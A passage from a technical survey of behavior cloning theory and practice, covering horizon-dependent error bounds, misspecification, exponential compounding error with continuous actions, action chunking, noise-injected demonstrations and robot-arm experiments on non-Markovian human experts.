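The third condition is that the expert is deterministic. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, two of its own runs can differ without either containing a mistake, and the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each action. The gap between the learner's expected total and the expert's then shrinks as 1/√n, so keeping it below a fixed level can take a number of demonstrations that grows with H². Foster and colleagues prove that interactive methods can't avoid this either. The growth is milder if no single action changes the expected total much in either direction once the expert takes over. If an action changes it by at most 1 unit, the 10 in the last row of the table becomes about 2. With a capped total, there is still no growth with H.

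These conditions aren't enough when a deterministic expert's actions are real numbers, such as steering angles. The clone never matches those actions exactly, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that fitting the demonstrations guarantees a good match only near the expert's own path.

Even where the conditions hold, no method can guarantee better than linear growth. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which every learner, interactive or not, does worse than the expert by at least order H/n. DAgger therefore can't always improve on cloning.

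### Walking, Atari and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by giving each clone the same network design as its expert, with fresh random weights, so that realizability held. They varied the length of a run from 50 to 500 decisions in Walker2d and the Atari shooting game Beamrider. They rescaled the scores so that the expert averaged 1 at every length, which corresponds to a capped total. The clone's shortfall was about the same at all lengths on Walker2d and shrank slightly with length on Beamrider, possibly because longer runs contain more examples.

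In the text task, a small language model had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets with exactly H symbols so that every bracket closed in the right order. The shortfall did grow with H in this task. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex rule, and therefore a larger Π. As evidence, they show that a measure of the size of the expert network's weights also grew with H. That measure is only a rough stand-in for the rule's complexity, so the result is consistent with the theory but not a strong test of it. In a fourth task, a simple game of steering a car between obstacles, both the shortfall and the weights grew slightly.

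Walker2d is one of the benchmarks that Spencer and colleagues had already called too easy, so a good result there is weak evidence about cars or robots that observe less than their teachers. The experiments also don't show that log loss was responsible, because clones trained on squared error did about as well on Walker2d and in the car game. Log loss did have one practical advantage in the Walker2d run that Foster and colleagues examined in detail, where the loss on held-out demonstrations predicted the clone's score well. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same held-out loss but very different scores.

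### When no available policy matches the expert

Realizability often fails outside such tests. When Π doesn't contain the expert, the problem is called *misspecification*. For example, a human driver uses sounds and memories that a network given only camera images lacks, and a small model may not have the capacity to reproduce a large one. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls assuming realizability impractical.

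Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close cloning then comes to the best policy in Π. They show that if the best policy is at a squared Hellinger distance d from the expert, log-loss cloning can choose one at a distance of about H × d, however many demonstrations it has. Error therefore again grows with the length of the task. If d = 0.001, the clone's distance from the expert is about 0.1 for runs of 100 decisions and about 1 for runs of 1,000, at which point it may bear little resemblance to the expert.

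The logarithm can make this even worse, because a policy that gives zero probability to something the expert did once has infinite loss, however good it is otherwise. A single unusual action in the recordings can therefore lead training to choose a vague policy over an excellent one. Rohatgi and colleagues can fix this by mixing the expert's own probabilities into the loss when they are available, as they are when one language model copies another, but the factor of H remains.

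They show that the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the factor. A method called the ρ-estimator compares each pair of policies in Π on whole runs, and replaces the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1 so that no single run can determine the result. It finds a policy whose distance from the expert is at most a constant times d, plus an error that shrinks with more data. But it must search for the policy that does best in its worst comparison, which is impractical for large networks.

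Adjusting the loss at each step can't achieve the same result. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that trains step by step, including forward training, has a worst-case factor of at least order H. But their example has d = 2^(−H), so for a long task even H × d is negligible. They leave open whether the same holds when the mismatch is large enough to matter. They also show that, for a simple family of text models, no efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard. When the text has only two symbols, extra computation can reduce the factor from H to about H/K, for any fixed K.

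### Why DAgger still helps

Foster and colleagues don't dispute that interactive methods have worked well in practice. Their result rules out only a method that beats cloning for every possible Π, and they suggest several reasons why DAgger might do better on a particular problem.

Misspecification is the most obvious way for quadratic growth to return. If even the best policy in the class Π makes wrong decisions at a rate ε on the expert's states, cloning that minimizes the number of wrong decisions can do worse than the expert by an amount of order H²ε. This may explain some of the 2011 results, in which every learner was linear.

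DAgger can also succeed by learning something simpler than the expert's full behavior. Foster and colleagues construct a task with only two decisions. The expert makes the first by an intricate, partly random rule, and a simple choice at the second can correct any mistake. Cloning has to learn the intricate rule, because a clone that gets the first decision wrong reaches states where it hasn't seen the correction. The more complex the rule is, the more demonstrations cloning needs. With DAgger, the learner makes the mistake, the expert shows it what to do next, and it learns the correction in a few runs. This gain does not depend on the length of the task. AggreVaTe can produce a similar gain by using information about the cost of each action.

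A learner could do better still by seeking out informative states. In another example from Foster and colleagues, asking the expert what to do in a state it never visits would reveal its whole policy, but neither cloning nor DAgger would deliberately go there. They call these examples somewhat contrived and offer them as starting points for a more detailed theory.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give an explanation that holds even when Π contains the policy the learner should copy. They suppose that the expert slips at random with probability η at each step, and that the learner should match the expert without the slips. A demonstration of H decisions contains no slip with probability (1 − η)^H. For 100 decisions, that is about one run in 170 if η = 5%, and one in five billion if η = 20%. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations cloning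 needs grows exponentially with H at the same rate, even if the learner knows how often the slips happen and what they look like.

Asking the expert to label the learner's own states avoids this exponential growth. The learner's action determines the next state, so a mistake by the expert corrupts one label without affecting the rest of the run. Over many runs, the learner can distinguish the expert's usual answer from the mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed then grows no faster than H².

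An experiment tested this by training small language models to add 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. With a reliable teacher, cloning learned fastest. In a second setup, the teacher had a 20% chance at each symbol of making its first mistake, and its output was random from then on. Cloning and the standard interactive method then learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher, while the paper's own interactive methods reached perfect accuracy.

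Sriraman and colleagues also ran a test on school mathematics problems, using a student model about a quarter of the teacher's size that probably couldn't match it exactly. All the interactive methods clearly beat cloning, even without added noise. When they made the teacher's output so random that it got every problem wrong, only one of their methods still learned anything useful.

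## 2022–2025: Continuous actions and exponential growth

The guarantee from Foster and colleagues depends on how many runs contain any disagreement between clone and expert. This measure works for discrete actions, such as pressing buttons or choosing letters, but a clone almost never matches a continuous action, such as a steering angle or motor torque, exactly, however much data it has. Theorists therefore began to study the size of the errors instead of their number, and found that small errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task, much faster than the quadratic growth of the 2010 bound.

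### Measuring size instead of frequency

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the difference with a simple learning problem. An unknown function assigns an action to every number between 0 and 1, and its output never changes faster than its input. The learner sees the exact output at n random points. It can learn the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case it has no chance of being exactly right at a new point. With 1,000 examples, the typical error is about a thousandth, but the error rate is still 100%, which makes the quadratic bound uninformative.

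Rounding every angle to the nearest tenth of a degree would make exact matches possible, but it introduces small errors that can also grow exponentially.

Simchowitz and colleagues instead measure the distance between the clone's action and the expert's in the states the expert visits. They take the root-mean-square distance at each of the H decisions and add these together. Below, "training error" means this sum. The cost of each decision is still between 0 and 1, but a small change in the state or action now changes it only slightly.

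### A stable system with an unstable clone

Take a system described by one number, x, its distance from where it should be. At each step the policy chooses a control, u (in this section u is not recoverability), and the next value of x is

x' = 0.9x + u.

In the system x' = 0.9x + u, any displacement shrinks by 10% per step when u = 0. The expert always stays at x = 0 with u = 0, so the demonstrations contain only zeros. A clone with the rule u = 0.2x fits them perfectly, but it turns the system into x' = 1.1x. A displacement of 0.01 then grows to about 1.2 in 50 steps, whereas with u = 0 it would have shrunk to about 0.00005.

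Extra accuracy helps little against exponential growth. If the nudge is half as large, x reaches any given distance only about seven steps later, because 1.1⁷ is nearly 2.

Engineers call a system stable if the effects of disturbances die out. The proofs use a strong version called exponential *incremental stability*, which compares two runs of the same system. Let g_t be the distance between their states at step t, and a_t the distance between their actions. The system is incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two runs,

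g_(t+1) ≤ Cρ^t g_1 + C(ρ^(t−1) a_1 + ρ^(t−2) a_2 + … + a_t).

The first term is the effect of a different starting state, and the rest is the effect of different actions. Each effect fades by a factor of ρ per step. In the example, C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, so an error of 0.01 in every action cannot displace x by more than 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the run. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues compare incremental stability to recoverability, since both limit the harm a past mistake can do.

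A system is *open-loop stable* if this holds for actions fixed in advance, and *closed-loop stable* under a given policy if it holds while that policy reacts to the state. The example is open-loop stable, but the clone makes it unstable in closed loop. If a clone keeps the system stable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that its extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its training error, where L is the most the clone's action can change per unit change in the state. This factor doesn't depend on the horizon H. For the gentler rule u = 0.05x, which gives x' = 0.95x, it is 41.

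Pfrommer and colleagues showed in 2022 that, if the system is stable with the expert in control, a clone never strays more than e from the expert's path as long as its action is within (1 − ρ)e/C of the expert's at every state within that distance. Its action errors there are too small to push it out. Suppose the expert in the example would leave u at 0 wherever it was. To keep the clone within 0.1 of zero, the condition requires its action to be within 0.01 of the expert's throughout that range. The rule u = 0.05x meets this requirement, but u = 0.2x does not. The two rules can't be told apart from the demonstrations, because the condition concerns states beside the expert's path and the data contain only the path itself.

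### Two systems with the same demonstrations

A learner that knew the system was open-loop stable could avoid the rule u = 0.2x by always doing nothing (u = 0), which fits the data equally well. Simchowitz and colleagues rule out this strategy with a pair of systems in which doing nothing is safe but differs from what the expert does.

The state now has two numbers, x and y, with a control for each, u and v. One setting of their construction gives these systems.

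| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.25x + 0.375y + u | −0.9375x + 0.375y + u |
| Next y | −0.375x + 0.5y + v | 0.5y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.25x − 0.375y | 0.9375x − 0.375y |
| Expert's v | 0.375x | 0 |

Each system is stable both on its own and under its expert's control. The demonstrations start at x = 0 with various values of y. Each expert cancels y's effect on x, so x stays at 0 while y halves at each step. The demonstrations from the two systems are identical, with u = −0.375y and v = 0 throughout, so more of them wouldn't help the learner tell which system it is in.

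1. To imitate the expert, the clone must learn u = −0.375y. Doing nothing would be wrong by 0.375y.
2. A smooth rule is nearly a straight line close to zero, so there the clone's rule is roughly u = ax − 0.375y. The data don't determine the number a, because x is always 0.
3. Under this rule the y terms cancel. The next x is (1.25 + a)x in system A and (a − 0.9375)x in system B.
4. Stability requires a to be below −0.25 in system A and above −0.0625 in system B, so no value works for both. The best compromise, about −0.156, makes x grow by 9.4% per step in either system, or 88-fold in 50 steps.

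System A is stable without control because a positive x pushes y down, and a negative y then pulls x back. When the clone copies the expert's cancellation of y, it removes this natural correction. The expert replaces the correction with the term −1.25x, but the demonstrations never show that term.

So far, nothing has pushed x away from zero, and a learner can copy a linear expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the runs in a separate region, where the correct first action is a complicated function of the state. The clone can only approximate this function, so its first action leaves x slightly off zero, and later steps magnify the error.

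Suppose the function has k inputs and a smoothness of s (roughly, how many well-behaved derivatives it has). With n demonstrations, a learner can get the training error down to about r = n^(−s/k). But for any method that produces "simple" clones, the family contains a system in which the expected extra cost is at least

c × min(1.05^H × r, 1/(ML²)),

where c depends only on k and s. L limits the slope of the clone's rule, and M limits how quickly that slope changes. A clone is simple if its average action is a smooth function of the current state alone and any noise it adds is the same in every state. This covers an ordinary smooth network trained on squared error. The second term is a ceiling on the guaranteed damage, and it is lower for clones with steeper or more sharply curved rules.

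Adding 100 steps to the horizon H multiplies 1.05^H by about 131. If the training error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, offsetting those steps takes 131², or about 17,000, times as many demonstrations.

The bound applies to any method that learns only from the recordings, even one that is given the cost function. It doesn't apply if the system's response to control is known, because the learner could then consider only clones that keep the system stable. Rajaraman and colleagues had already found that such knowledge slows the growth of error in discrete worlds.

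### Unstable systems, and ways around the bound

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that don't settle if left alone, such as a broom balanced on a hand. Even though the expert keeps the system stable, any method that learns only from the expert's recordings can have an extra cost of at least a constant times min(2^H × r, 1), whatever kind of policy it produces. At that rate, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 steps. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, about 63 for H = 1,200.

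In one dimension, a learner can avoid exponential growth even if the system is unstable. Suppose the system is either x' = 1.1x + u or x' = −1.1x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. Any smooth rule u = kx makes |x| grow by at least 10% per step in one of the two. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several other kinds of policy that avoid this growth.

- A policy with a clock can alternate between u = 1.1x and u = −1.1x. One of these brings x to exactly zero, so the error lasts at most two steps. If the wrong one comes first, it multiplies x by 2.2.
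- A policy with a memory can work out the sign from how the system responded to its first action.
- A policy can flip a coin at each step to choose between the two. After ten steps, the chance that x is still not zero is 1 in 1,024, although in that case an initial 0.01 has grown to about 27.
- A policy with no clock, memory or randomness can divide the values of x into bands that get narrower towards zero, and use opposite signs in neighboring bands. A wrong correction soon carries x into a band with the right sign. Such a rule is extremely jagged near zero.

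The same tricks work on the stable pair of systems behind the main theorem. The coin flip isn't a simple policy because its randomness depends on the state, with larger jumps when x is larger. For a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, Simchowitz and colleagues prove only a weaker bound. This bound allows large errors to be rare and uses a cost measure that gives more weight to rare, high-cost runs. Error can still grow exponentially up to a ceiling, which falls more slowly than the training error as data are added.

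Changing the data can also prevent exponential growth. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in all directions, the performance gap between ordinary cloning and the expert is at most proportional to H times the training error, plus a small term for states at the edges of the data. This holds even if the system is unstable without the expert. In the two-system example, demonstrations with x slightly away from zero would show how the expert corrects it.

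Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of system A. They trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations and ran them for up to 32 steps from 80 starting points. As training continued, the ordinary clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its largest displacement in actual runs rose. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy.

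A diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action over several rounds of refinement, did better than the ordinary clone. Its advantage grew when it executed four or eight actions between observations. The blog post *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially* uses the theorem to explain why such methods work on robots. It suggests that a diffusion policy can keep both possible corrections as separate options, while a simple policy has to commit to one. Simchowitz and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, and they ran these tests on a system designed to be hard.

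### Clones with equal loss and unequal rewards

An ordinary training run can also produce both stable and unstable clones. Training adjusts a network in small updates, each based on a random batch of examples. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found that these updates could make the reward from complete runs swing sharply while barely changing the clone's imitation loss. Two versions of a network saved close together can therefore look equally good on recorded data but perform very differently when run.

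In the one-number system, for example, the rules u = 0.05x and u = 0.15x both have zero loss on the demonstrations. Under the first, a nudge of 0.01 shrinks to less than 0.001 in 50 steps, and under the second it grows to 0.11. A small random change in the network's weights can move the clone from one rule to the other. Simchowitz and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from feedback between the system and an imperfect clone, and can arise even when the system itself is stable.

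Block and colleagues' remedy is to keep a second copy of the network whose weights are an exponential moving average of the original's. After each update, the program moves the copy's weights a small fraction of the way towards the current ones, and the engineer then uses the copy. If the updates make the slope of the clone's rule jump between 0 and 0.15, the copy's slope stays near 0.075, and the system becomes x' = 0.975x, which is stable. Averaging requires no new demonstrations, but it only removes the jitter. If the slope jumps around an average of 0.2, the averaged clone is unstable too.

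Block and colleagues also analyze a "cliff loss", in which performance collapses past a threshold, and show that averaging helps there, though it doesn't help on convex problems (where the loss is bowl-shaped) if the update size is already ideal. They found similar swings in text generation, so the effect isn't limited to continuous actions.

### Action chunks

An *action chunk* is a sequence of actions that a policy predicts at once and executes, in whole or in part, before its next observation. Zhang and colleagues show that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is open-loop stable. During a chunk, the policy can't respond to its own drift with increasingly large wrong corrections, and the effects of its earlier errors fade.

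In the earlier example, the clone u = 0.2x acts in the system x' = 0.9x + u. To choose several actions at once, it has to predict how x will change. If it incorrectly models the system as x' = 0.5x + u, it predicts that x will shrink to 0.7 of its value at each step under its own control. Starting from x = 1, its chunk of actions is 0.2, 0.14, 0.098 and so on. Applying this chunk in the real system gives x = 2 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.7^ℓ after ℓ steps.

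| Actions executed per look | x is multiplied per chunk by | A nudge of 0.01 after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.0009 |

With six or more actions per chunk, the error shrinks, even though the clone's rule and its expectations are both still wrong.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The real system must be open-loop stable, and each chunk must consist of actions that would stabilize some imagined system, which may be quite different from the real one. The clone's error over a run, measured in squared distances, is then at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The chunks must also be longer than a threshold, but this grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants, so fairly short chunks are often enough. Lengthening them further adds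 little and increases the time during which the policy can't react.

Whether the exponential lower bound applies depends on how many actions the policy executes before predicting again. If it predicts sixteen but executes only the first, it still reacts to every new state, so the bound still applies.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used a six-dimensional version of Simchowitz and colleagues' hard system. They trained clones on 100 demonstrations of 64 steps, with chunks of 1 to 16 actions. All the clones had training errors of at most one millionth. When the clones ran on the system, errors grew exponentially with short chunks, and longer chunks reduced this growth. The training did nothing to enforce the condition about an imagined system, so chunks can help even when nobody has checked that condition.

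Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them. In simulated manipulation, executing several actions per observation (chunking) raised success rates. Without such a controller, chunking can make results worse, and it made them much worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable in open loop.

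### Noise in the expert's actions

For an unstable system, the lower bound rules out any remedy that uses only the expert's ordinary demonstrations, so Zhang and colleagues change how the demonstrations are collected.

1. The expert performs half of the demonstrations normally.
2. In the other half, the program adds random noise to each action before the system carries it out. The noise is equally strong in every direction.
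3. As in DART, the program records the action the expert intended, without the noise.
4. The learner trains an ordinary clone on both halves together.

Unlike DART, which adapts the noise to the clone's errors, this procedure collects all its data in one round, before there is a clone.

Suppose the system is x' = 1.2x + u, and the expert's rule is u = −1.2x, which returns x to zero in one step. Undisturbed demonstrations contain only zeros, so the rule can't be learned from them. With noise of size 0.1, the expert is often about 0.1 away from zero and responds with a control of about 0.12 in the opposite direction. If the clone's actions in those states are accurate to within 0.01, the slope of its rule is accurate to within 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, so it lies between −1.3 and −1.1 and the clone keeps the system stable. If the noise is only 0.01, the same accuracy determines the slope only to within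 1. The clone's rule might then be u = −0.2x, under which a displacement never shrinks.

Larger noise therefore gives a better guarantee, up to a limit set by how smooth the expert and the system are. With noise of size σ, the clone's error over a run of H steps is at most a constant times H/σ² times its error on the mixed demonstrations, where both errors are measured in squared distance. Under a further assumption about how the clone's errors are distributed, the effect of H becomes negligible once there is enough data.

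Zhang and colleagues show that noise doesn't have to push the system in every possible direction, although earlier theory often required this. A clone's errors and the added noise both enter the system through its actions, so when the system strongly amplifies errors in some direction, it also amplifies the noise there, and the demonstrations include large displacements with the right corrections. In directions where noise barely moves the system, small errors by the clone barely move it either.

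The noise-free half of the demonstrations is also needed. Suppose the state is a long list of numbers, and without noise the expert brings them all to zero in one step and keeps them there. With noise, the system almost always lands some distance from zero, because the random disturbances are very unlikely to all be tiny at once. The noisy demonstrations then contain no examples at zero, where the expert spends nearly all its time without noise. A clone could fit every noisy demonstration perfectly and still act wrongly at zero, and a single noise-free demonstration would reveal the mistake.

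### HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues tested noise on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and each demonstration lasted up to 300 steps. The researchers trained five clones for each setting and evaluated them on 100 runs. For comparison, they gave DAgger and DART the same total number of demonstrations, split into five rounds with retraining after each.

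On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise significantly improved the clone's reward, raising it to the level of DAgger and DART. The strongest noise changed each of the six motor commands by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Clones trained on the intended actions did better with larger noise, while clones trained on the noisy actions failed badly. The share of undisturbed demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

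On Humanoid, noise helped reliably, but DAgger and DART could do worse. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because DAgger's partly trained policies performed poorly and DART shaped the noise too aggressively. A Humanoid run ends when the robot falls, so a policy that falls early gives the expert few useful states to label. Laskey and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in their humanoid test.

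These results show that asking the expert for corrections isn't always necessary, even in systems that are unstable in open loop. They are weaker evidence about which method is best, because DAgger's results depend on the number of rounds and how often the expert acts, and because Zhang and colleagues leave studying the added benefit of repeated interaction to future work. The researchers also caution that equally strong noise in every direction may be unsuitable for robots doing delicate work.

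### Why Walker2d showed no such growth

These results seem to conflict with Foster and colleagues' 2024 finding that a clone's error need not grow with the horizon. That finding held in their Walker2d test, even though the task has continuous actions.

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the clone's distribution over complete runs to be close to the expert's in Hellinger distance. With deterministic policies and discrete actions, the clone can reproduce the expert's run exactly. If the policies are deterministic but the actions are real numbers, a clone that is off by 0.0001 at every step never reproduces a run exactly, so the distance is as large as it can be. If the expert's actions are random, a slightly different clone can still assign similar probabilities to the same actions, and the distance can be small.

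The table compares what the theorems establish when each method's conditions hold. The lower bounds describe the worst system in a family.

| Setting | Extra cost | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions, deterministic expert | At most linear in H, or independent of H if the total cost is capped | Cloning with log loss and shared parameters |
| Continuous actions, system stable with the clone in control | At most a fixed multiple of the training error | Any such clone |
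| Continuous actions, open-loop stable system | At least of order 1.05^H × r, up to a ceiling | Simple clones, however trained |
| Continuous actions, open-loop unstable system | At least of order 2^H × r, up to a ceiling | Every non-interactive method |
| Continuous actions, well-spread demonstrations | At most of order H × training error, plus a small term | Smooth, deterministic clones |

The Walker2d test also fits the continuous theory. The lower bounds prove that there are systems on which every simple clone fails, but Walker2d may not be one of them. If a clone keeps the walker stable, its small errors fade, however long the run. The expert's runs may have varied enough for the clone to learn the necessary corrections, or the training may have favored a stable rule for some other reason. The test shows that continuous actions don't always lead to exponential growth. On HalfCheetah,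 which also has continuous actions, adding noise greatly improved on ordinary cloning, so good results on one simulated robot may not carry over to another.

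## 2023–2026: Robot arms, action chunks and human corrections

By 2026, policies trained by behavioral cloning could screw a leg onto a simulated table and tip a single pill out of a real bottle. Nearly all such policies act in chunks, carrying out several actions before taking a new observation. The 2025 theory explains how chunking can stop small errors from growing, but not whether this is the main reason it works in practice. Two 2026 studies tested that question, and both traced part of the benefit to a different problem, which is that most robot policies, unlike people, don't remember what they were just doing.

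### ACT and Diffusion Policy

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trace the current form of action chunking to two methods from 2023. ACT, by Zhao and colleagues, controls low-cost robot arms in delicate two-handed tasks. Diffusion Policy, by Chi and colleagues, generates a chunk of actions by refining random noise. Earlier robot policies had also predicted several actions at once, but they usually executed only the first before predicting again.

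Both methods predict a sequence, or chunk, of the demonstrator's next actions from only the latest one or two frames. ACT can average the predictions that overlapping chunks give for the same moment, with more weight on older predictions. Zeng and colleagues report in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that policies of this kind act for as long as half a second to a second without a new observation.

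Chunking can greatly improve success rates. Lazzati and colleagues trained diffusion policies on human demonstrations of Tool Hang, one of the hardest tasks in the Robomimic simulation benchmark. The policy succeeded in 28% of runs when it executed one action per observation and in 75% when it executed chunks. Success typically rises with the number of actions per observation, but eventually falls because the robot reacts too late.

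Zhao and colleagues attributed the gain to making fewer decisions. A 30-second task at 10 actions per second has 300 decisions, and executing eight actions after each observation reduces this to 38. Lazzati and colleagues note that the smaller H greatly improves the quadratic bound, H²ε, only if ε stays the same, and a chunk of eight actions offers more chances for a mistake than a single action does. If the chance of a mistake per chunk is 8ε, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the task is still about 300ε, and the bound doesn't improve.

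It is also odd that imitation learning needs chunks, because robots trained by reinforcement learning or controlled by planning with a model do best when they replan as fast as possible, as Zeng and colleagues point out. Chunks can cover the delay while a network computes its next prediction, but that can't be the only reason they help, since they also help in simulators, where the simulation pauses while the network computes.

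### Experts with a memory

A policy is *Markovian* if its action depends only on the current observation. A *non-Markovian* expert also uses earlier events or a plan that nobody else can see. People are nearly always non-Markovian, even when they try not to be.

Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a person steering a simulated arm to open a drawer. The arm moves down to the handle, stops for several steps, perhaps while the person checks the grip, and then pulls. Nothing in view changes during the pause, so a policy whose only input is the current view can't distinguish the start of the pause from its end.

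Suppose the recording contains ten identical views, nine followed by waiting and the last by pulling. A clone that reproduces these frequencies has a 90% chance of waiting at each step. It often pulls too soon, and 4% of the time it is still waiting after 30 steps. A clone that always picks the likelier action never pulls. The cars that never restarted at traffic lights failed in much the same way, although they could see a cue for when to move.

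A policy can also get stuck in a loop by combining movements from separate demonstrations. In one demonstration, the person backs the arm away from a socket to realign it, and in another, moves it from the realigned position towards the socket. Both movements are reasonable, but a policy with no memory may alternate between them until time runs out.

Executing more actions per observation makes both failures less likely because the policy makes fewer choices in ambiguous views. Zeng and colleagues reason that if a policy executes n actions per observation, and its observations are not synchronized with the pause, it has a 1/n chance of observing at any given ambiguous step. A chunk that starts just before the drawer pause can contain the whole wait and the pull that follows. A chunk longer than a loop carries the arm past the point where the loop would repeat.

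These failures begin in familiar states, so covariate shift doesn't explain how they start. In the terms of the 2024 theory, they come from misspecification, because no policy that sees only the current view can match the expert. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues therefore doesn't apply. A wrongly timed action can still cause drift afterwards. In the drawer task, the one-step policy left the demonstrated path at the pause and ended up in states the person had never visited.

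### Taking the memory away

Zeng and colleagues tested how much memory matters by changing the expert while keeping the policy and its training the same. Their diffusion policies took the latest two frames as input, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them. In the main task, a simulated arm picks up a table leg, inserts it into the table top and screws it in. At 10 actions per second, the longest executions lasted 1.5 seconds.

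Three experts each provided 200 demonstrations of this task:

- A memoryless script chose each movement from the current and previous states, both of which the policy could also observe.
- The same script with added memory chose hidden offsets for its path at the start of each run. It also stayed in some phases for a hidden number of steps, up to 16, and repeated its alignment movements up to three times.
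- A person steered the arm by remote control.

Policies cloned from the person did best when they executed an intermediate number of actions between observations. Policies cloned from the memoryless script did best with one action per observation, and their success fell almost steadily as the number of actions increased. When the script was given memory, policies cloned from it also did best with an intermediate number.

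Comparing the person with the memoryless script would be weak evidence by itself, because scripts are also more consistent than people. The script with added memory makes the case much stronger, because it is otherwise the same program.

The team also compared people with memoryless experts on three more simulated tasks and found the same pattern in each: pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a gear onto a shaft, and completing any four of seven kitchen jobs. In the kitchen, the team had to tell the clone which jobs the script would do and in what order, because that order would otherwise have been a memory hidden from the clone.

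The failures at short execution lengths also fit the explanation. The arm hovered over the table leg, repeating plausible approach movements without picking it up, or kept aligning the leg with the socket without inserting it. In the block task, it jittered between pushing the block to the right and moving around it to push it up. In the kitchen, it approached the light switch, suddenly turned towards a knob and hit something.

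Executing many actions between observations caused different failures. In the furniture task, most of these failures occurred because the arm missed the socket or the table top slid away while the arm was screwing in the leg. Policies that observed the scene more often could correct their aim and rarely failed in these ways. Nothing in these scenes moved unexpectedly on its own, so frequent observation helped by letting the policy correct the robot's own errors. Chunking gives up some of that correction for more consistent behavior.

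### How much is left for compounding error

If chunks help mainly by limiting compounding error, they should be less necessary when that error is reduced in other ways. Zeng and colleagues tried other ways of reducing it on the furniture task, starting with more demonstrations, which are more likely to cover the states the clone reaches.

With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless scripted expert, the policy did best when it executed four actions per observation. Because the expert had no hidden memory, the researchers attribute this advantage to compounding error. The advantage disappeared at 200 demonstrations, and increasing the number to 1,000 favored shorter executions only slightly.

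They also ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, the training method based on expert takeovers. In each round, they ran the current policy until it had failed 50 times, and a person marked when each failed run first went wrong. The script took over from that point, and they added 40 successful corrections to the data. They did this for every combination of five execution lengths and both scripts, so one person had to mark 1,500 failed runs.

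After three rounds, the best execution length had not noticeably changed for the expert with memory and had become only slightly shorter for the memoryless one. The corrections fixed missed insertions and screwing failures, but they didn't stop the endless realignment, because the correcting expert also acted on hidden memory, so its corrections were as ambiguous as the original demonstrations.

This limits DAgger as well as cloning. If the same view is labeled "realign" in one case and "insert" in another, no memoryless policy can fit both labels, and extra rounds of DAgger just add more contradictory labels.

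Zhang and colleagues' noise method also raised success at some settings but didn't clearly favor shorter executions. Zeng and colleagues don't consider that a clean test. Noise can push the script into a later phase and then back, which adds ambiguity and favors long executions. It also makes the later actions in a recorded chunk less accurate, which favors short ones.

These tests provide good evidence that, with a moderate amount of data, compounding error had little effect on the best execution length in this task. Compounding error may still have lowered success overall, since the same remedies raised it. The tests covered only one task, and 120 corrections are a modest addition to 200 full demonstrations.

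### Giving the policy a memory

A policy given more past observations should have less need for action chunks. Zeng and colleagues trained policies on 200 human demonstrations of the furniture task, with between 2 and 20 frames as input. Policies given two frames worked best when they executed six actions before observing again, while those given 16 or 20 frames worked best with one or two.

The team then compared policies trained on demonstrations from the script with memory. With 200 demonstrations, long-memory policies still did worse if they executed fewer than four actions per look. With 1,000 demonstrations, a long-memory policy that executed fewer than four actions per look succeeded in 93.2% of runs, while the best two-frame policy, which executed six, succeeded in 90.6%. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so the difference is only 13 successes and could be due to chance. The change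 in the best execution length is better established than the gain in success, because it appeared in all four simulated tasks.

They also tested two tasks on a pair of real arms. In one, the robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle into its cap, which requires it to stop tipping as soon as the pill falls. In the other, it had to slide a slip of paper, without creasing it, into a plastic bag barely wider than the paper. People spent 1.34 hours giving 516 demonstrations of the pill task and 5.24 hours giving 540 of the paper task.

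| Frames seen | Actions per look | One pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% | 75% |

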